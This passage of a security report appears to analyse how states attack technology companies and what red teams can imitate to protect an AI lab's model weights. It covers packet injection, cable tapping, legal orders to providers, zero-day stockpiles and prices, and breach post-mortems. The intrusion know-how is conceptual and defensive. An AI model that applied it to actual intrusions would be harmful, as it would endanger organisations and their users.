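Each connection uses sequence numbers to keep its data in order, and the browser accepts a forged reply only if it carries the expected numbers. There are more than four billion possible values. An attacker who can see the request can read the right numbers from it, but anyone else has to guess them before the genuine reply arrives.

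The forged reply also has to arrive before the real one. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a request to a website's server 3,000 kilometres away and the server's answer take at least 30 milliseconds in total. For a sensor and shooter 200 kilometres from the target, the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, which leaves up to 28 milliseconds to react. An attacker on another continent would usually be too slow. *Attacking Tor* (Schneier, 2013) explains that the NSA therefore put QUANTUM servers at key places on the internet's backbone, the high-capacity links that join large networks, and relied on secret partnerships with American telecommunications companies to do so.

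Other states have similar positions. In *China's Great Cannon*, Marczak, Weaver and colleagues (2015) traced an attack on GitHub to a system on the links between China and the rest of the internet. The system intercepted requests from outside China to servers of the search company Baidu and answered about 1.75 percent of them with a malicious script that made visitors' browsers flood GitHub with traffic. The researchers warned that China could use the same system to attack specific individuals. The intruders known as Salt Typhoon hacked into phone companies' networks.

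Website operators responded to QUANTUM INSERT by encrypting their connections. An attacker can still forge a reply to an encrypted request, but the browser will reject it unless the attacker has the website's secret key. Most large websites now encrypt everything, which leaves the attacker with old sites, badly designed software updates and other unprotected traffic. Defenders can also look for the attack. The genuine reply usually arrives after the forged one, and in 2015 the Dutch security company Fox-IT published ways to detect such pairs, which have the same sequence number but different contents.

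A red team can imitate this attack if its client lets it watch and send traffic at the office gateway. The team would be even better placed than the NSA because it would be closer to the target. The technique is not secret, and a public tool called airpwn could do much the same on wireless networks in 2004. The test would show whether staff computers still send requests that an attacker can answer, and whether the lab's monitoring detects the duplicates. The team would still need a browser exploit to take over an up-to-date laptop. If it had none, the client could give it a compromised laptop to continue from.

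### The attack on Belgacom

GCHQ used QUANTUM INSERT against Belgacom, Belgium's largest telephone company, according to slides from Snowden that Der Spiegel published in September 2013. The British operators looked for engineers with good access to important parts of the network, then sent them forged copies of LinkedIn and other pages to infect their computers. From there they moved to the systems of BICS, a Belgacom subsidiary that carries calls and data for mobile phone companies worldwide. They wanted to reach its roaming routers, from which they could attack the phones of people travelling abroad. Der Spiegel reported that GCHQ's access dated from 2010. Belgacom announced the intrusion the same month the slides were published.

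GCHQ did not confirm the operation, so most of what the public knows about its purpose comes from a few slides in which the operators described their own success. But the choice of targets fits other documents. In an internal post that The Intercept published in 2014, an NSA employee explained how to hunt for system administrators by finding their personal webmail or Facebook accounts in intercepted traffic and then using QUANTUM against those accounts. Administrators were targeted because they held the passwords to networks of interest, even if they were of no interest themselves.

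An AI lab also has engineers whose accounts give access to many systems, and a LinkedIn page may name their employer and speciality. Encrypting web traffic is one defence, but a stronger one is to give these engineers separate computers for administrative work, with no web browsing or email. An attacker who takes over an engineer's everyday laptop then still has to get into the administrative computer. A red team can test this step well by starting from the everyday laptop, without any help from a telephone company.

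A commercial red team has more trouble reproducing the second half of the operation. GCHQ attacked Belgacom to reach its customers, and a state might attack a lab's internet provider for the same reason. The lab cannot authorise an attack on the provider, so it can only let testers act as though they controlled the connection, for example from a router that the lab owns and puts between its network and the provider's.

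### Taps between data centres

QUANTUM changes traffic, but a state can also learn a great deal by collecting traffic without changing it. In October 2013 Gellman and Soltani of The Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, in a joint programme called MUSCULAR. According to one NSA document, there were more than 181 million new records in the 30 days before 9 January 2013, or about six million a day.

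Google already encrypted traffic between its users and its front-end servers. Those servers removed the encryption, and data then moved between data centres in readable form, over fibre that Google leased or owned. An NSA analyst had drawn this on a slide, with a smiling face at the point where the encryption ended. The NSA and GCHQ needed only access to the cable and did not have to break any encryption or get into a Google computer. They got that access outside the United States through a telecommunications company that the documents did not name.

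The NSA denied that it collected data abroad to get around American legal limits. It could also require Google to hand over the accounts of particular foreign targets, but tapping the links gave it data in bulk without asking the company.

Google had begun encrypting the links before the story appeared and sped up the work that year. Yahoo finished encrypting its own by the end of March 2014. This defence matters to AI labs because a lab that trains a model at one site and runs it at another has to move the weights between them. If the link is unencrypted, someone who taps it can collect a complete copy without entering the lab's systems or setting off any alarms on its servers.

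A lab can easily test for this weakness. Its network engineers can copy the traffic from a link and give it to the testers, who look for anything readable. The testers don't need a state's skill or even a long contract for this. They would learn less about how well the lab protects its encryption keys, which takes a separate test of the machines at either end. RAND's experts rated states well above criminal groups at eavesdropping, but that advantage lies in getting access to the cable, which is worth much less once the link is properly encrypted.

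### Section 702 and help from American providers

A government can order a company to hand over data instead of tapping its cables. In the United States, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies require American communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies can also require phone and internet companies to give them access to internet backbone traffic, according to KTVZ. They use the law on hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

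The law lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on a renewal, but the collection continues. A court approves its scope for a year at a time, and an approval remains valid even if the law lapses. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Providers must keep complying until then. The government has asked Congress to restore the law, but on 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would do so. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' messages.

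Rudd calls this collection one of Cyber Command's primary sources of intelligence on cyber threats and says nothing else matches its speed and reliability. Rudd had an interest in saying so during the debate over renewal and was talking about defence, but the same messages would also help an attacker. An engineer's email can reveal who approves access requests, which supplier maintains the servers and when the person responsible for security is on holiday. An attacker who knows this can write a much more convincing deceptive email, or do without one.

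For an American lab, the more likely danger is that another government makes similar demands of providers in its own country. For a lab in Europe, Section 702 itself may matter if non-American staff use American email or cloud services. In both cases, end-to-end encryption protects the contents of messages. Only the sender and receiver have the keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. The provider may still have records of who wrote to whom, and when.

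A lab can imitate this kind of access quite closely for accounts it controls. If employment and privacy law allow it, an administrator can export several employees' work mailboxes and give them to the red team before the test. Comparing the results with those of a team that starts with only public information would show how much the mailboxes help. The lab can't provide access to employees' private accounts or phone records, which an intelligence service would probably also want.

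### Britain's order to Apple

The British government can give a different kind of order to a provider that cannot read its customers' data. A technical capability notice, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, requires a company to keep the ability to help with investigations. The main dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that stores the encryption keys for most of a user's iCloud data only on the user's own devices. Apple therefore cannot read that data, even when it receives a lawful request.

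Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025, after press reports of a secret notice, and challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order in September. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges in the case, recount these reports in their judgment of 19 November 2026. They add that Apple's first claim was dismissed because of "a change of circumstances" and that it began a second in July 2026.

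The government wanted to neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that the judges rejected this and stated that the government had given Apple a notice. They have not ruled on whether it is lawful, and its contents remain secret. A full hearing is due in the first half of 2027. The government says it never has direct access to a company's systems or data, and that the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. Users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

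Keeping the keys away from the provider was evidently effective enough that the government used the law against it. A lab can protect files it stores with a cloud company in a similar way, by encrypting them before upload and keeping the keys on its own equipment. An order to the cloud company would then produce only unreadable files. This works for stored copies of model weights, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If that computer also belongs to the cloud company, the lab needs hardware that hides its memory from the computer's owner, and it has to trust the hardware's maker.

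Secrecy makes it hard for a lab to know whether any of its suppliers has received such an order. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A smaller supplier is unlikely to have more freedom to warn its customers. Rather than rely on the supplier's answer, the lab can give testers everything the supplier could read or control in the lab's account and ask them to recover the weights. If the testers failed, the result would be fairly informative, because it depends much more on where the keys are than on how good the testers are.

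### China's National Intelligence Law

China's National Intelligence Law, which took effect in 2017, covers far more people than the American and British powers over providers. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request necessary help from organisations and individuals. Western governments have cited the law as a reason to keep equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, out of mobile phone networks.

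Lawyers disagree about how much the text of China's National Intelligence Law requires. Huawei relied on a legal opinion that Chinese law gave the government no power to make it put backdoors in its products. In a 2019 article on that opinion, Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, argued that it paid too little attention to how power works in China, where a company cannot count on the courts to protect it from the state. Jeremy Daum, in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), thinks that critics exaggerate what the law's words require, but also that those words are not the main source of the state's influence over companies. The text does not show how often agencies ask for help or how often people refuse, and no leak has documented the law's use as Snowden's files documented American collection.

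A lab can reduce what any one supplier or employee can give away. It can require two people to approve access to the weights, record every use of that access and inspect software from suppliers before installing it. These measures do not require guessing whom a state might pressure, and they also work against employees who act for money or out of resentment.

In a red-team test, a lab can ask an employee to play someone whom a state has pressed into helping. The employee gives the red team real credentials, answers its questions about internal procedures and approves its requests, while the rest of the staff are not told. The team can then find out how far it can get with one cooperative insider and who notices. The test would not show whether a real employee in that position would agree to help or would go to the security team first.

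## Measurements of zero-day supply, lifetime and price

The experts Nevo and colleagues interviewed rated states far more capable than criminal groups of having many zero-days ready at once. No state publishes how many it holds, so researchers instead measure how long a zero-day stays secret, how often two people find the same one, how many are detected in attacks, and what buyers pay.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

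The most detailed public data on zero-day lifetimes come from a private firm. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a collection of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a vulnerability research group to which they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treat the collection as a rough stand-in for a capable state's arsenal.

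Three analysts went through BUSBY's code and notes to find out when it had discovered each flaw and when it had finished a working exploit. They then searched security bulletins, mailing lists and databases for signs that an outsider had found the same flaw. An exploit "died" on the day an outsider made public any of the flaws it used.

Of the 127 exploits with dates complete enough to analyse, 63 had died by March 2016. An average of those 63 lifetimes would have been too short, because it would have left out the exploits that were still alive. Ablon and Bogart therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that counts each survivor for as long as researchers observed it. They estimated a constant risk of death of 0.145 a year, so a share of e^(−0.145t) survives after t years. The average lifetime is 1/0.145, or 6.9 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years).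 A quarter of the exploits died within about 18 months, and about half within five years.

The average depends partly on the assumption that the risk stays the same beyond the ten or so years of data. BUSBY also held back 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive to share. If these were still in use, the true average may be longer. The figures measure only secrecy from the public, so a flaw that another state had secretly found would still count as alive. All the exploits predate the AI systems that now search for flaws, and those systems could shorten lifetimes.

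Ablon and Bogart looked for features that might predict a zero-day's lifetime, such as the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the software's source code was public. They found none, although with only 63 deaths in the data they could easily have missed one. On this evidence, a state can't keep its stockpile usable by collecting only zero-days that are likely to last.

Exploits took much less time to build than they were likely to last. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. In 71 percent of cases it took 31 days or less, and the slowest took 955 days. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw took about a month on average, so a successful project might take seven or eight weeks in total.

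### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

Ablon and Bogart also estimated the share of a stockpile that outsiders discover and publish in a year. They divided the 14 years into one-year periods and removed the dead exploits at the end of each. In the median year, 5.76 percent had died. The figure was 0.87 percent for 90-day periods and 40 percent for the whole 14 years, so a rediscovery rate is hard to interpret unless its period is given.

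Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rate in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For 12.7 percent of the flaws, at least two parties had independently reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

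The two studies sampled different flaws. Herr and colleagues used serious flaws reported to the software's makers, whether or not anyone could have built a reliable exploit from them. BUSBY chose flaws that looked useful for breaking in and turned most of them into working exploits.

The searchers also differed. Many software makers pay for vulnerability reports, which draws many people to the same popular products, often with the same automated tools. The Chrome data include Google's own testing system as one of the finders. Ablon and Bogart compared one skilled private team with everyone who published, and such a team may look where others don't.

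Herr and colleagues could also see duplicate reports only until a fix became public, since few people report a flaw the maker has already fixed. They therefore think their rediscovery rates are probably too low. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries they counted came within a month of the first report.

They disputed that the yearly rate could be as low as 6 percent, but accepted that they could not say what their own rates meant for an intelligence agency's stock. Neither study measured how often two states find the same flaw. Two agencies that want access to the same products might do so more often than BUSBY and the public did, or less often if each stops looking once it has a few flaws in a product.

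### A stock of 50 after three years

Suppose that a state holds 50 zero-days and finds no more. If outsiders discover 5.7 percent of the remaining stock each year, the number left after three years is 50 × 0.943³, or about 42. Ablon and Bogart's own life table, which follows each exploit from the date of its discovery, gives a faster decline:

| Years | Left at a loss of 5.7 percent a year | Left according to the life table |
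|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 47 | 40 |
| 3 | 42 | 32 |
| 5 | 37 | 25 |

The 5.7 percent is a median over calendar years, so a few years with heavy losses hardly affect it. The life table counts every death and shows that new exploits were especially likely to die, with 21 percent doing so in their first year, so it is the better guide for a state that has just built its stock. Applying the Chrome and Android rates as yearly losses would leave between 24 and 35 flaws after three years, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than the gap between their best-known numbers.

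A stock of 50 zero-days is plausible. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the US government held dozens, not hundreds or thousands, though he had to rely on public statements and leaks.

Defending a lab against 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending it against two. Imagine that an intruder must pass five barriers to reach the weights, such as the remote-access gateway, an employee's browser and the software that separates virtual machines. An attacker with two zero-days can use them to open at most two barriers. It needs stolen passwords or mistakes by the lab to pass the other three, and a lab that avoids those mistakes can stop it. (Some single steps use up several flaws: the attackers in Operation Triangulation chained four zero-days to take over an iPhone.)

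Now suppose that the attacker's 50 flaws are in 50 of the 100 products that companies like the lab use most, and that for each of the five barriers, there are three products in which a flaw would let the attacker through. The attacker has about an 88 percent chance of being able to pass any given barrier, and about a 50 percent chance of being able to pass all five. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why fixing individual flaws helps much less against a large stock. If the lab catches an attacker using a zero-day, an attacker that had two loses half its stock, but one that had 50 still has 49.

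A lab facing the larger stock has to assume that any product may fail and limit what an intruder can do next. Ablon and Bogart recommend designing systems on that assumption. They also recommend physical isolation, because virtual machines have flaws of their own. BUSBY had five exploits for virtual-machine software, and by March 2016 outsiders had exposed at most one of them.

### Zero-days found in attacks

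Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 before a fix was available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

Google could link 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 to a type of attacker. According to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*, it attributed 18 of these to commercial spyware firms and 15 to state espionage groups, including likely cases. Criminals accounted for the remaining nine. This was the first time in Google's records that it had attributed more zero-days to spyware firms than to states. Without the likely cases, the counts were 15 for spyware firms and 12 for states, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*.

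Governments are the main customers for commercial spyware, so many of the attacks in the spyware column were probably also carried out for governments. A government without an agency like the NSA can buy spyware that includes access to zero-days.

None of these figures measures how many zero-days anyone holds. Google counts only flaws that somebody has caught in use and disclosed, and it could not attribute more than half of those. An attacker who uses a zero-day rarely and carefully may never appear in the count. Charrier and colleagues think they are missing attacks on edge devices in particular, such as the routers and remote-access gateways that connect an organisation to the internet. Most of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state groups were in edge devices and security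 products. A lab that monitors its laptops closely may therefore still miss attacks on the devices that connect it to the internet.

### How states fill their stocks

States find some zero-days with their own staff and buy others. In 2013 the US government reportedly spent $25 million on exploits. That would buy 250 to 500 exploits at $50,000 to $100,000 each, the range Ablon and Bogart later found typical of sales to governments. Buyers usually demand exclusive access, and some lease an exploit for about two years instead of buying it. Bought zero-days may not last as long as those found in-house. The five that BUSBY bought from outsiders all died, after an average of 1.4 years, but five are too few to prove much.

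A state can also steal material that helps it find more zero-days. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign that targeted technology companies' internal documents and possibly their source code, and they attribute it to Chinese espionage groups. An agency that has a product's source code can look for flaws that would be hard to find without it.

In the United States, a government agency that learns of a zero-day is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from several agencies then decide whether to tell the software's maker, so it can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret for intelligence and police work. They consider how many people use the product, how valuable the access is and how likely someone else is to find the flaw, which is why rediscovery rates matter to them. The rules the White House published in November 2017 require officials to reconsider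 each retained flaw every year.

An agency may keep a flaw out of the process if an agreement with a foreign partner or a company restricts disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw because it had not bought the technical details. The intelligence agencies later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had at first held back. They did not report how many they had kept, so the figure is little help in estimating the size of the stock.

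Since September 2021, China has required companies that make or supply network products there to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The regulation also forbids people to publish a flaw before a fix exists, with few exceptions, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The government can therefore learn of a flaw weeks before most users can protect themselves.

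The rule's text does not order companies to help with hacking, but a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese zero-day attacks. Neither proves that a particular report led to a particular attack, and Chinese groups used zero-days heavily before the rule existed.

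The Chinese government has put pressure on companies that report flaws elsewhere first. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that runs on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains the software. China's industry ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

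China's rule gives the state a supply of flaws that other people paid to find, and a private tester has no equivalent source. The American process only covers whether to keep or release flaws that agencies already have.

### What a zero-day costs

Ablon and Bogart calculated a minimum price for an exploit from labour alone. A developer's salary of $150,000, plus 40 percent for the employer's other costs, comes to about $805 per working day. Finding a flaw took about 21 working days and building the exploit about 16, so the labour comes to roughly $30,000. This excludes equipment and searches that found nothing.

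Prices depend much more on the target and the buyer than on the hours of work:

| What changes hands | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw reported through a public reward platform, on average | $300 to $650 | 2015–2016 |
| Most exploits sold to governments | $50,000 to $100,000 | About 2016 |
| More expensive exploits sold to governments | $150,000 to $300,000 | About 2016 |
| iPhone exploits, as offered by the broker Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million | 2024 |
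| A complete set of exploits for an iPhone or Android phone, as offered by the Russian broker Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | 2023 |

The first three rows come from Ablon and Bogart, and the brokers announced the other two themselves. The rows are not a price index, because a phone exploit that works without any mistake by the victim has always cost far more than an ordinary one. Brokers also advertise their highest offers to attract sellers, and traders told Ablon and Bogart that people in the business often exaggerate prices in public. Operation Zero was still offering millions of dollars for phone flaws in February 2026, according to *Former L3Harris Trenchant boss jailed for selling hacking tools to Russian broker*.

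A large state can replace lost flaws cheaply. By the life table, a stock of 50 loses about six a year over the first three years. Six replacements would cost about $180,000 in labour, or $600,000 at a price of $100,000 each. Even at $5 million each, they would cost $30 million, less than 5 percent of the 2013 budget of GENIE, the NSA's implant programme. A red-team firm could afford the cheaper flaws, but it would have to recover the cost from clients that use the affected products.

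### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Private companies build exploits good enough for the most capable states. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops them for the US government and selected allies. L3Harris formed Trenchant from two firms, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Azimuth had made the tool the FBI used to unlock an iPhone in 2016.

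Much of what the public knows about Trenchant comes from the prosecution of its general manager, Peter Williams. Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from around 2007 to the mid-2010s before joining Linchpin, according to Lawfare. Lawfare also cites reports that Trenchant had separate teams for zero-days in Chrome and iOS. Between 2022 and 2025, Williams stole eight exploits or parts of exploits and sold them to Operation Zero. The broker's clients include the Russian government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. In February 2026, a US court sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*.

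The Williams case is a rare source of real prices. According to The Hacker News (2026), prosecutors put the sale of eight items at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, or up to $500,000 each. Williams reportedly received only $1.3 million, about $160,000 per item. Neither figure is a normal market price, because the items were stolen and the broker also paid for technical support. Trenchant estimated its loss at $35 million, which suggests that the tools were worth far more to the company than to Williams.

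Trenchant is evidence that former intelligence operators at a private firm can build the exploits a state needs, if the firm has specialised teams and a government to pay for them. But Trenchant's customers paid for secrecy and restricted use, so a bank or an AI lab that hires a red team does not get access to those exploits, even if some of the testers once helped to build them.

A state can also lose zero-days to theft, which the rediscovery rates do not measure. Operation Zero did not have to find the flaws independently, and if its customers kept them secret, BUSBY's analysts would have counted such exploits as alive.

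### Zero-days in commercial tests

Nobody has published a count of how often commercial testers use undisclosed zero-days. Ablon and Bogart write that many tests and attacks, perhaps most, rely on flaws that are already public. Commercial testers also have reasons to do without zero-days. One takes about 37 working days to produce when all goes well, and a client may get more from those days if the testers look for weak passwords and badly configured accounts instead. The client can also give the team the access that a successful zero-day would have provided.

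One research company told Ablon and Bogart that its consultants found more zero-days while working for clients than its research team did. Researchers may need a month to buy and set up a complicated business product before they can examine it, but at a client's site it is already running. Many of these flaws are in specialised software, such as programs for law firms or hospitals. An AI lab also has plenty of its own software that outsiders can't buy and study, and a red team with access to the code could find flaws there that no broker sells.

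Consultants who find a zero-day at a client's site report it immediately, but the product's maker may need weeks or months to fix it. Google's Project Zero normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Until a fix is available, the client may have to isolate the product or switch it off.

Using a zero-day in a test also creates risks. An exploit that works in the lab may crash a client's server, and an intruder already in the network could copy the code. Keeping the flaw secret for later tests would endanger everyone who runs the product. A state unit accepts that danger, sometimes even to its own citizens, and can keep using an exploit for years. A tester who reports the flaw may be able to use it in only one test, or a few before it is fixed.

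Some companies sell zero-days by subscription. Subscribers receive details of flaws that have no fix yet, and use them to check their own products or test clients' networks. One seller, Exodus Intelligence, used to keep such flaws from the products' makers indefinitely, but announced in 2016 that it would disclose each one 90 days after notifying the maker. A red team with a subscription has a small, changing stock of flaws that it shares with other customers, and it can use a flaw only where the client runs the affected product.

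A few testing firms also do serious research. In December 2020 a researcher at DEVCORE, a Taiwanese company that sells red-team exercises, discovered the first of the flaws now called ProxyLogon, which together let an attacker take over a Microsoft Exchange email server without a password. DEVCORE reported them to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. The security company Volexity later traced attacks using one of the flaws to 3 January, and Microsoft attributed the early attacks to Hafnium, a group it says is sponsored by the Chinese state. DEVCORE looked for a leak from its own systems and found none, so it and the attackers may have discovered the flaws independently. Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, two months after the first known attacks.

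## Investigations of state breaches at technology companies

A state's stock of zero-days matters less to a lab if the state's hacking units usually get in by other means. After a serious intrusion, the victim or an official inquiry may publish a post-mortem explaining how the attackers got in and what they did. Post-mortems of six intrusions at Google, FireEye, Kaspersky, Microsoft (twice) and F5 show which steps required a zero-day or a state's resources, and which a hired team could have repeated. All five companies had strong security teams, and FireEye, Kaspersky and F5 are security companies.

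### Operation Aurora at Google

In mid-December 2009 Google detected an attack from China that had stolen some of its intellectual property. The same attackers had hit at least 20 other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). They also wanted to read the Gmail accounts of human rights activists.

The attackers got into Google through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that had no fix, according to a report copied to the Information Security News mailing list. The New York Times reported in April 2010 that a Google employee in China had clicked on a link in an instant message. From the employee's computer, the attackers moved to software developers' computers at Google's headquarters, and then to a store of source code that included Google's login system. Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property* describes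 similar attacks on other victims, using targeted messages and custom malware.

The campaign began in the summer of 2009, according to The Washington Times (2010), so the attackers may have had up to six months. Google did not announce when they entered its own network or how it noticed them.

The browser exploit was the only part of the attack that was hard to obtain, and a private security company, BugSec, had already found the flaw it used. BugSec reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2009, but Microsoft had not yet released a fix. A commercial red team could also have found the flaw, but could not have counted on finding it during a contract of a few weeks. If Google had given the team an infected laptop, the team could have attempted every step that followed the employee's click.

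Google could have consented to all of this on its own network. It almost certainly would not have let outsiders read activists' email, but the testers could have targeted dummy accounts instead.

### SolarWinds and the theft of FireEye's tools

The attackers who stole from FireEye in 2020 got in through a supplier, SolarWinds, which sells a program called Orion that large organisations use to manage their networks. SolarWinds later dated the first signs of intruders in its own systems to January 2019. That autumn, the intruders rehearsed by adding harmless code to Orion. In February 2020 they put a program on the server that builds Orion from its source code. Whenever the server built a new version, the program swapped in a source file containing a backdoor and afterwards restored the original.

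SolarWinds signed the backdoored update like any other release, and from March 2020 as many as 18,000 customers installed it. The backdoor stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers. They went further at only a few of these organisations, which the White House put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

Security staff at FireEye, one of the companies, saw that someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes without the employee's knowledge. On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored group had stolen the tools FireEye's red teams use to test customers. Five days later, it published its discovery of the backdoor in Orion. Fortune (2020) reported that investigators suspected hackers close to the Russian government, and in April 2021 the US government blamed the SVR. By the time FireEye noticed the intrusion,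 the group had been inside SolarWinds for almost two years, but inside FireEye for less than nine months if it entered through Orion.

SolarWinds never publicly established how the intruders first got in. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged, in a lawsuit it later dropped, that they logged in to the company's remote-access system with stolen credentials, which is an ordinary method. None of the publicly known steps clearly required a zero-day. Swapping the source file took skill and close knowledge of how SolarWinds built its software, but a good private developer with access to the server could have written the program that did it.

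A private firm would have had more trouble matching the 14 months between the entry and the first infected release. No contract would have let it infect thousands of bystanders to reach about 100 targets. FireEye could not consent to a test on SolarWinds' behalf, and SolarWinds could not let testers send its customers a backdoor. But FireEye could have had testers place a harmless backdoor on its own Orion server to find out whether its staff noticed what the testers did next.

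The theft also gave outsiders a rare description of a leading commercial red team's tools. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) quotes a company statement that none of the stolen tools contained a zero-day exploit. FireEye published a list of 16 publicly known flaws that the tools could exploit, along with more than 300 countermeasures. The company had reason to reassure its customers, and outsiders never saw the whole collection, but its statement fits Ablon and Bogart's observation that many tests, perhaps most, rely on public flaws.

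### Operation Triangulation at Kaspersky

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, discovered an attack on its staff in 2023 because its researchers were monitoring traffic on the office Wi-Fi. Kaspersky's *Coruna* (2026) reports that several iPhones were behaving suspiciously. The attackers had targeted dozens of senior employees, according to SecurityWeek's *Mysterious Apple SoC Feature Exploited to Hack Kaspersky Employee iPhones*. Security Affairs reports that the campaign had been running since at least 2019. The spyware was stored only in a phone's memory, so a restart erased it, and by default it removed itself after 30 days. Nobody has published how long it stayed on each phone.

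Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), three of the company's researchers, called it the most sophisticated attack chain they had ever seen. It began with an iMessage attachment that the phone processed without showing its owner anything. A flaw in the handling of fonts let the attachment run its own code, and a second flaw gave that code access to the phone's whole memory. The attackers used a third flaw to bypass the hardware protection that recent iPhones have for the most sensitive parts of memory.

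Once they controlled the phone, they erased their traces and opened an invisible web page that checked whether they had the right victim. They loaded the spyware only after this check, using a fourth flaw, in the Safari browser, to break in again. All four flaws were zero-days.

The third flaw is the best evidence of unusual resources. The attackers got past the hardware protection by writing data to parts of the chip that Apple's own software never uses, along with a check value calculated from a special table. Larin and colleagues searched Apple's device files, published source code and firmware and found no reference to these parts. They first took the check value for a secret code, but in January 2024 the hardware specialist Hector Martin recognised it as an error-correcting code, a standard way to catch faulty data.

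Nobody has explained how the attackers learned to use the feature. They may have worked it out by experiment, which would have taken skill and time, or they may have had confidential documents about the chip. A private firm could develop that skill, but stealing the documents would be illegal.

Russian agencies blamed the NSA for Triangulation, The Stack noted, but private developers may have written part of the exploit chain. In March 2026 Google and the security company iVerify described Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits that had passed from a surveillance company's customer to other attackers. Kaspersky found that one of Coruna's five exploits for the core of the operating system was an updated version of one from Triangulation. In a separate announcement, Kaspersky (2026) said it was "confident" that the same author had written the exploits used in both.

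*Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that the company's subsidiary Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna. If they and Kaspersky are both right, a private company may have helped build a hacking tool that Kaspersky's researchers ranked above everything else they had seen. These inferences rest on similar code and anonymous sources, and they do not identify who attacked Kaspersky. They are consistent with the Williams case, in which Trenchant had exploits worth stealing.

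Rocky Cole of iVerify told WIRED that Coruna cost millions of dollars to develop. Few red-team clients would pay that much, and fewer would let a firm use up the flaws in one test. A firm could instead use exploits that other researchers later built from the published details, but those work only on phones without Apple's fixes.

Kaspersky could have authorised an attack on company phones, though messages to them also pass through Apple's servers. It would have needed employees' consent to attack their own phones. A cheaper test would be to equip volunteers' phones with a harmless program that sends traffic similar to the attackers'. This would test the monitoring that caught them, without needing any of the four flaws.

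### Storm-0558 and the stolen Microsoft key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's online email, the company's identity system issues a token, which the mail servers accept in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key and the servers check the signature, so anyone with the key can make tokens that open other people's mailboxes.

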